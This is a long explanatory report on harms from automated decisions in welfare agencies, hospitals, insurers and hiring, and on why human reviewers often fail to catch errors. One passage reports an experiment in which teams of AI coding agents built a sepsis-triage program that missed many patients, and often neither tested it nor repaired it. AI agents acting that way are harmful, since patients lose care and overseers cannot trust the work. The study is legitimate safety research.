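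A University of Michigan law clinic was among the first to raise the alarm, and the car workers' union joined a federal lawsuit in 2015. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional rights, and the state then settled the case for $20 million. Neither the agency's review nor the lawsuits produced a count of deaths or family separations.

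### How a guess became a debt

In each country, officials used something easy to compute in place of something they needed to know. They used average income instead of actual earnings, treated gaps in paperwork as proof of cheating and, in Michigan, treated an unanswered questionnaire as an admission of guilt. Agencies can't avoid such proxies altogether, and a department that used averages only to choose whose payslips to request from employers would have done little harm. The problems began when staff stopped collecting evidence and based their findings on the proxy alone.

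Robodebt and MiDAS moved the burden of proof onto citizens. A state that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under these systems people had to disprove it, often within days and with records the agency was better placed to obtain. People who were ill, had moved house or didn't understand the letter lost by default. A manager who looked only at the totals would have mistaken their silence for successful detection.

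In Australia, appeals could not keep up with automated reviews. Staff had once carried out about 20,000 of these income reviews a year, and by late 2016 the software was starting about 20,000 a week. Each appeal still needed a claimant with the energy to bring it and a tribunal member to read the file. In the Netherlands, more judges would not have solved the problem, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Parents who appealed before then could lose even if the tribunal handled their case promptly and carefully.

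Correcting the error would also have cost the agencies money. Australia's cabinet had already budgeted for the savings, so a minister who admitted the flaw would have created a shortfall. In Michigan, the penalties went to the agency that imposed them. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* alleged that the agency's income from penalties rose from about $3 million to $69 million in little more than a year. Dutch politicians had passed two tougher fraud laws by 2014 after a public outcry, and leniency would have been hard to defend. These financial and political pressures help explain why the schemes continued for years despite warnings that would have stopped a loss-making one, though they don't prove that anyone wanted false debts.

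### Was any of this AI?

A sceptic can fairly object that these were bad policies carried out with simple arithmetic. Ministers chose averaging after lawyers had warned against it. The Dutch authority's harsh recoveries began years before its risk model, and even a flawless model following the same rules would have reclaimed a year's allowance over a missing signature. Clerks with calculators could have done the same, but more slowly. Better technology might even have helped. Australian employers now report wages to the government each payday, which removes most of the need to average.

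The objection is right that these cases are weak evidence about machine learning. They are included because the definition of embedded AI used here is broad. But speed was one reason a bad rule could produce unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The objection is weaker in the Dutch case, because the risk model there learned from data. However, nobody has established how many of the victims the model selected, and group investigations picked out many without it.

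More recent systems give better evidence on whether learning from data avoids the problem. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. It still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The team reweighted the training data to correct this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city dropped Smart Check, which was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

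Amsterdam's model therefore had a subtler form of the old weakness. It learned from the cases that earlier officials had chosen to investigate, which are only a proxy for the cases where something was wrong. But the city measured the errors, published them and stopped before the model became part of its routine. If more agencies did this, machine learning in welfare could do much less harm than Robodebt did.

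Language models make a different kind of mistake, one that the person affected may be unable to detect. The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. The tool saved them an average of 23 minutes per case. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and fewer than half of the users who tested the tool said it gave them the correct information. At that rate, 100,000 cases would produce 9,000 faulty summaries that someone would have to find. A Robodebt victim with old payslips could redo the calculation on paper, but an asylum seeker may never learn that an official relied on a summary, let alone that it left out the reason for fleeing.

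The trial is evidence of a likely source of harm, found while the Home Office could still fix it. It did not show that anyone was wrongly refused asylum, and officials still had the full transcripts. The same financial pressure exists in newer systems. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. Only a clinician can refuse payment, but the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare adjusts that share for quality, which should weaken the incentive to refuse, but a company still earns more when Medicare pays for less treatment.

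## What happens when hospitals, insurers and employers rely on AI?

Hospitals, insurers and employers seldom face a public inquiry like the one into Robodebt. Outsiders know their software mainly through academic tests, which measure errors but rarely injuries, and through lawsuits that are still undecided. The evidence of harm is therefore weaker than it is for welfare agencies, but the evidence of benefit is much stronger, and some of it comes from large randomised trials.

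### Two hospital tools that failed outside tests

Many US health systems offer extra nursing support and quicker appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals bought software that ranked patients by risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely sold product at an academic hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

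That assumption fails when some patients have worse access to care. Two people might have the same diabetes and heart disease, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't easily take time off work or reach a clinic and costs $9,000. Software that forecasts both bills perfectly will still rank the second patient as healthier. In the United States, that patient is more likely to be Black, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains. The product predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have exposed the problem.

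Among patients at the cutoff score for automatic referral to extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients above that cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites these two percentages as a warning to developers.

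The researchers later built a corrected version of the algorithm that ranked patients more fairly. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the results came from one algorithm at one medical centre. Checking for the same fault now takes little data. The bias-detection method AEquity found it with a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. The original study did not count how many people became sicker because they missed out on a place.

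The other well-known failure concerned sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection that is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Epic, a large seller of electronic patient record software, offered a program that scored each patient's risk from the record and alerted staff when the score crossed a threshold. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of those it flagged had the condition. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* gives these results as a reason for further tests. Staff were already treating many of the patients it caught. Only 7% of all septic patients were flagged by the software after doctors had failed to treat them promptly.

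Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such programs by the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the illness scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

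The second version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But most alerts are still false, largely because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it. Most people would call a program accurate if it caught 40 of them and wrongly flagged a fifth of the other 950, but it would raise 190 false alarms and only 40 true ones.

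The program also scores the same patient repeatedly. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, version two had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. When counted by prediction, it produced roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses have to answer individual alerts, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they experience.

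### What insurers have admitted, and what they deny

Older Americans can choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount per member. An insurer keeps more of that money when members spend fewer days in nursing facilities after a hospital stay.

Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program from the insurer's sister company naviHealth. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care that person should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, with staff who missed it at risk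 of discipline. Potter is a former insurance executive and a critic of the industry, but he treats the case's most quoted number with caution.

The "90% error rate" refers only to denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of those were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 100,000 patients were denied, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no evidence from appeals about whether the other 99,800 denials were correct. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be far below 90%, though an insurer with sound methods still should not lose 90% of appeals.

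Federal inspectors have since found something similar in decisions about admission to skilled nursing facilities. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite inspector-general reports on requests from June 2024. The company refused 12.9% of requests for admission and reversed 99.7% of the refusals that plan members appealed. The patients whose refusals were reversed had qualified for care but had to appeal to get it. But the inspectors looked at admissions, while Lokken's insurer cut short a stay that had already begun, so the reversal rate does not measure how often nH Predict is wrong.

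The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' earlier staff report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), contains more evidence that automation may have increased refusals. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating the review process. In 2021 one of its committees tentatively approved a model after hearing that early tests had produced faster reviews and more refusals. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true of some cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's later record on appeals. The Senate staff did not determine whether software or people had caused the rise.

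UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no court has ruled on the point. The surviving claims are about contracts: UnitedHealth promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide, and the plaintiffs say that software did. The magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about how the program works and what it was meant to achieve, but not its data or source code (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The plaintiffs could therefore win without the public learning how accurate the forecasts are. They have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

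Cigna's PxDx system is cruder. It flags claims in which the treatment doesn't match preset criteria, and a doctor can then refuse them in batches. In their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), patients allege that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The numbers come from documents obtained by ProPublica. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called ProPublica's story "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how and when it uses the process.

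Nobody has established how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. A doctor who spends a second on a claim hasn't read the patient's file, but may sometimes be able to see without it that a test doesn't match a diagnosis. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In it, both sides proposed that the plaintiffs file for class-action status by 29 October. Trial was set for 30 November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

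### Screening job applicants

An employer that receives 800 applications for a job may have time to read only 50, and screening software can help narrow them down. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, which offers a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts the skills named in the job posting and the applicant's CV, compares them and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A recruiter can ignore the label, but if she starts with the strong matches and stops after 50 applications, a "fair" label has much the same effect as a rejection, even though the software hasn't rejected anyone.

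Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and was turned down every time. He sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 reported submitting hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews. Their age claim is for disparate impact, so they don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), they must show a significant disadvantage for older applicants, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disadvantage.

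The 2025 order only allowed lawyers to notify other applicants, and more than 15,000 have since joined. In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, also let a disability claim proceed. The plaintiffs say the software can screen out people through "proxy indicators" of illness such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This is close to the depression-screening system that Tufekci imagined in 2016. Workday replies that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions. In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* recorded that Lin had refused the company an immediate appeal on the age claim.

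Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse class-action status for the other claims. Its lawyers argue that no evidence shows the software scored most of the 15,000 people. They add that the plaintiffs described the same silence and rejections from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is useful but fairly weak, since most applications fail anyway and individual accounts would not reveal a modest bias. A statistical test would settle more, but the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. For now, nobody outside the company can say whether the software disadvantages older applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

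Controlled experiments can isolate bias, which the lawsuit has not yet done. Jiafu An and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), had language models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. Because the names were random, differences in average score had to come from the models' response to gender and race rather than from differences in experience. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, and Black men lower scores than similar white men. At a typical cutoff, the gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Developers have since replaced these models, and an employer's instructions might widen or narrow the gaps, so the experiment is better evidence that such bias occurs than of its size in 2026.

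### Would people have done better?

The recruiters, doctors and claims reviewers whom this software assists or replaces also make mistakes and discriminate. The important measure is therefore counterfactual harm, the harm the software causes beyond what would have happened without it. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 100 good applicants and recruiters would have wrongly rejected 120, the tool has done some good, even though 100 people have a real grievance.

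In hiring, solid evidence supports this objection. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. That gap is similar to those An and colleagues found in language models, although their study projected hiring rather than measuring replies. Having a model instead of a person read applications first might therefore make very little difference to a Black applicant, except that a popular model could repeat the same bias at many employers.

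Automation can also help applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. The experiment covered one kind of work, mostly in the Philippines, but the applicants were seeking real jobs.

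Insurers refused a lot of care without much help from AI. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it held training sessions for its reviewers. UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals in June 2024, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals, so company policy can evidently produce high refusal rates without that program.

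The best evidence of benefit comes from medicine. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the others. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings.

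Finding more tumours is not always good, because some would never have caused illness. The trial also followed the women for cancers that appeared between screening rounds, often because screening had missed them. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was worse, and it was not. A health service that refused to use such software would also harm some patients.

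Microsoft's results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, are more dramatic but further from the clinic. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October, in which the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%, which is evidence that the system is good at more than medical puzzles. The study did not measure whether real patients recovered, and a generalist facing a very hard case would normally call a specialist.

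The counterfactual objection is weaker where automation makes a new kind of decision affordable. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of those 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours instead of 100. Cigna might have hired the doctors, but it might also have found the review too expensive and paid many of the claims. It may therefore be right to compare a bulk refusal with no refusal at all, rather than with a refusal by a careful human.

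### From a trial to a budget

A trial tests a tool together with the rules for using it. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, and two read the most suspicious ones. A hospital short of money could drop the second reader or let the software clear low-scoring scans alone, but the trial's results would then no longer apply. Two years of data also could not show whether radiologists who read fewer scans gradually lose their skill.

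Patients also differ between hospitals, which is one reason Epic's first sepsis model did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. Even an accurate forecast can cause harm when it is used as a limit. Suppose nH Predict forecasts a stay of 17 days because half of similar patients needed less time and half needed more. That estimate is accurate for planning. But if managers make 17 days the limit for each patient, half of the patients lose care they need, even though the software is the same.

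An AI tool can also work as its owner hoped and still leave patients worse off, because the owner decides what counts as an error. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" for hospital admissions. According to the Senate staff report, CVS found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should refuse. CVS later deployed an AI program to cut spending on nursing facilities. The company first expected to save about $4 million a year, and within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

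The Swedish researchers could find the cancers that screening missed, because those women fell ill and entered the medical records. Insurers get much less feedback about their mistakes. Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, by software and by hand. Members appealed about 12% of these refusals and, Potter notes, won more than 80% of those appeals. In the other 2.8 million or so cases, the insurers saved the money and didn't find out through an appeal whether the refusal was a mistake.

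## Why does a human reviewer often fail to stop the harm?

Almost every system described so far had a person near the end of the process. Cigna's doctors signed its refusals, allegedly after 1.2 seconds each. Dutch officials checked the applications the risk model picked out. Michigan's unemployment staff had a part in many of the false fraud findings. Governments and companies often answer worries about automation by promising that a human will make the final decision. In war, the same promise formally distinguishes a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon.

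Software often makes professionals more accurate, but the evidence on whether they notice its errors is much less encouraging.

### Automation bias

A new reviewer probably checks the software's answers against the evidence at first. She finds that they are nearly always right, and her attention moves to other work. After a few weeks she reads each file only far enough to confirm the software's answer, so a rare wrong answer looks the same to her as the correct ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010, also traced automation bias to how people divide their attention. Language models make the problem harder because they supply a fluent explanation with each answer, and the explanation can be convincing even when the answer is wrong.

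In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. It was probably about twice that in the three cases with errors, since both groups got the same advice on the other three.

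The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than none. Part of the gap may be the benefit that the other doctors got from good advice. But the trial is fairly strong evidence that a short course in spotting AI mistakes doesn't make doctors reliable at it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI answers, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

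In 48 of these decisions, the doctor was right at first and the software was wrong. The doctor kept her own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought none of the citations supported the software's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where she thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. Developers add citations partly to make checking easier, but here convincing citations may have led doctors to give up correct answers.

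Automation bias also harmed real patients long before language models. In one study described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

The harm from the bias depends on how often the software is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and pathologists lost a correct diagnosis by adopting the model's error in only 12. A hospital would probably accept those 12 errors because a larger number of diagnoses improved. Robodebt and MiDAS were wrong far more often than this model.

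### Lack of time

Suppose an office has one reviewer for 1,000 recommendations a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 8.3 hours, a full working day without a break. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of those 50 errors, the reviewer stops 15 and approves the other 35 each day.

A reviewer may also reject correct recommendations. If she catches 15 of the software's 50 errors but rejects only 2% of its 950 correct recommendations, she adds 19 errors, and the office ends up with 54 instead of the 50 it would have made without her. These figures are invented, but in experiments reviewers have made the results of good software worse.

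In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system would have done better alone. Participants overruled many of its correct answers and accepted many of its wrong ones.

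A reviewer under time pressure gathers less evidence, so her first opinion is weaker and she has less reason to prefer it to the system's answer. Hua's participants changed their answers more often when they had two seconds to view the photographs than when they had ten. On the pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer cut their accuracy by 44% in the two-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition, but each condition had only two such pairs, so the difference could be chance. Participants didn't need any experience of checking identities, and trained facial examiners do much better.

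The best experiment on professionals under time pressure is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI estimate. Each time, half of the images had a time limit. The AI was a real model that made large errors on about half of the images, and it improved the experts' estimates on average. In 7% of the assisted estimates, however, an expert who had been on the correct side of a threshold used in genetic testing moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

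The researchers had predicted that a time limit would make the experts' harmful changes of mind more frequent. It did not, but it appeared to make the mistakes larger. The team's earlier report, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), found that the final estimate in these cases was off by about 19 percentage points without a time limit and 28 with one. There were only 38 such changes, so the size of the difference is uncertain. By the same threshold, the software led experts to correct 29 wrong estimates, fewer than it made worse. Average accuracy still improved, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have missed this.

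### Deskilling

Even a reviewer with plenty of time must be able to do the task herself, and she may lose that ability once a machine does the task for her. This loss is called deskilling. In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and searches the picture for growths. If software draws a box around anything suspicious, she can wait for the box instead of searching. One study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had such software. If the habit of searching weakens, nobody will notice while the software works, but she will be worse at finding the growths it misses.

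In late 2021 four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software of this kind. Doctors then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 from the three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

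The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the researchers' adjustments may not have fully accounted for this. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can make a large difference to what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so it isn't clear that the decline put patients in danger.

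A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

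Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible because the Polish doctors, whose unassisted performance fell, were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, deskilling might be real but temporary. The Polish decline may also have had little to do with AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American before the Norwegian results appeared that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

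Neither study shows that hospitals should switch the software off. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with this kind of software and 36.7% without it. A hospital that keeps using it may well find more adenomas even if its doctors become slightly worse at finding them alone. The danger arises if the hospital also relies on those doctors to notice when the software fails.

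### Blurred responsibility

People who have the skill and time to fix a problem may still leave it alone because they think it is somebody else's job. A hospital may assume that the developer of an AI tool tested it on patients like the hospital's, while the developer assumes that the hospital will do so. A doctor who notices a strange result has reason to think that one of them has already dealt with it.

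A controlled experiment on this would be hard to run with whole hospitals, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports one on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders that ran on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

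With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two.

According to another model's review of the transcripts, teams were less likely than lone agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to attempt a repair when they did. Across all the models, the lone agents' programs caught 24 points more cases than the teams' did. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The team members' tendency to stay within their own modules seems to explain most of the difference, although something else about a run could have made both the agents more careful and the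 program safer.

Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one coder as safety lead and letting it change any file worked better, and adding a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable approach. On the sepsis task, that combination brought teams using every model back to roughly the level of a lone agent.

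A second task used a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The ranking of remedies was similar, but the gaps were smaller, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference on this task. All the models came from one company, and AI agents do not worry about their jobs or being sued, so the experiment is only suggestive about human offices. But it is direct evidence about offices that replace a single AI reviewer with a team. Adding reviewers may do little if none of them is responsible for the whole result.

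### Who gets the blame, and what the signature is for

Even if responsibility was vague before an accident, one person can quickly get the blame afterwards. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if she is blamed for the failure of an automated system she barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person is harmed and the system is protected.

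One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial cooling tank, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had known about problems with the plant's filters and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

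Before the 2018 Uber crash, engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake. According to MIT Technology Review, Uber was free of criminal liability a year later, while the safety driver still faced a possible manslaughter charge. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In the imaginary office above, nobody could have carefully examined all 1,000 files in a day. A manager could still discipline the reviewer for any of the 35 errors she let through, and could probably show in each case that a careful person would have caught it. But treating each error as a lapse is unfair to her, and it doesn't reduce the number of errors because the workload stays the same.

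Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021) surveyed 40 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that they assume people can supervise the algorithms, although the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. The rules then help legitimise flawed systems. An agency that could not otherwise defend an inaccurate algorithm can say that a human checks every case, and the vendor can say that its product only advises. In an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green and a co-author extended the warning to "meaningful" human involvement.

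Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when employees took part, which is some reason to keep human reviewers. Green's argument is stronger against treating a reviewer as sufficient protection than against having one at all. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The same demand could reasonably apply to an army that says an officer approves every target.

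### When review does help

It helps if reviewers form their own opinion before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with wrong advice from a supposed AI system. They were more accurate when they had to commit to a judgment before seeing the advice. This is only partial protection, since the dermatologists and the face-matchers also answered first and many still gave way. The order may also matter less when the advice is good. In a trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

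An organisation can go further and never show the reviewer the software's answer. It then combines the two judgements, or re-examines the cases where they disagree. Hua and colleagues cite earlier face-matching studies in which statistically combined judgements were more accurate than either people or algorithms alone. But a person must do the whole task, so the organisation loses most of the time it hoped to save. It could still use this method for a random sample of cases, or for the few with the most serious consequences.

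Reviewers also need the authority to refuse without being punished for it. The safety leads in Srinivasan's experiment could rewrite anybody's code, but UnitedHealthcare's staff risked discipline if they strayed too far from the software's forecast. Authority over single cases may not be enough, since tribunal members kept rejecting Robodebt's averaging and their rulings didn't stop it.

Reviewers need a manageable workload to catch errors. In a study of laboratory staff who screen cell samples for signs of cancer, cutting the time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7 raised the rate of missed abnormalities from 3.8% to 7.0%, according to *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*. The article also notes that the US regulator had doubled the daily limit for such staff from 100 slides to 200 if they used an automated imaging system.

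Sorting cases by risk can help without hiring more reviewers. The reviewer with 1,000 recommendations could spend two minutes on each of the 250 riskiest and let the rest through, which would take the same 8.3 hours. If those 250 contained 40 of the 50 errors and she caught 70% of them, she would stop 28 errors instead of 15. The Swedish breast-screening trial sorted scans in a similar way, but people still read every scan. Sorting fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong recommendation, because nobody then reviews it.

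Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out, because they can't judge this well on their own. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* found that AI made 65 of 185 medical students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than the remaining students did, so students could tell little from a strong influence about whether it had helped. Zhou's endoscopy unit in California tracks each doctor's detection rate and works with those whose rates are low. A programme like this could also detect deskilling if doctors did some examinations without the software.

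Benefit offices and insurers rarely learn whether a reviewer decided correctly unless someone appeals. They could check by mixing in cases whose correct answer they already know, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto luggage scans. Michigan learned how many false findings its staff had missed only when it went back over the cases, too late to help the staff judge them better.

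## What harms appear only when many organisations adopt AI at once?

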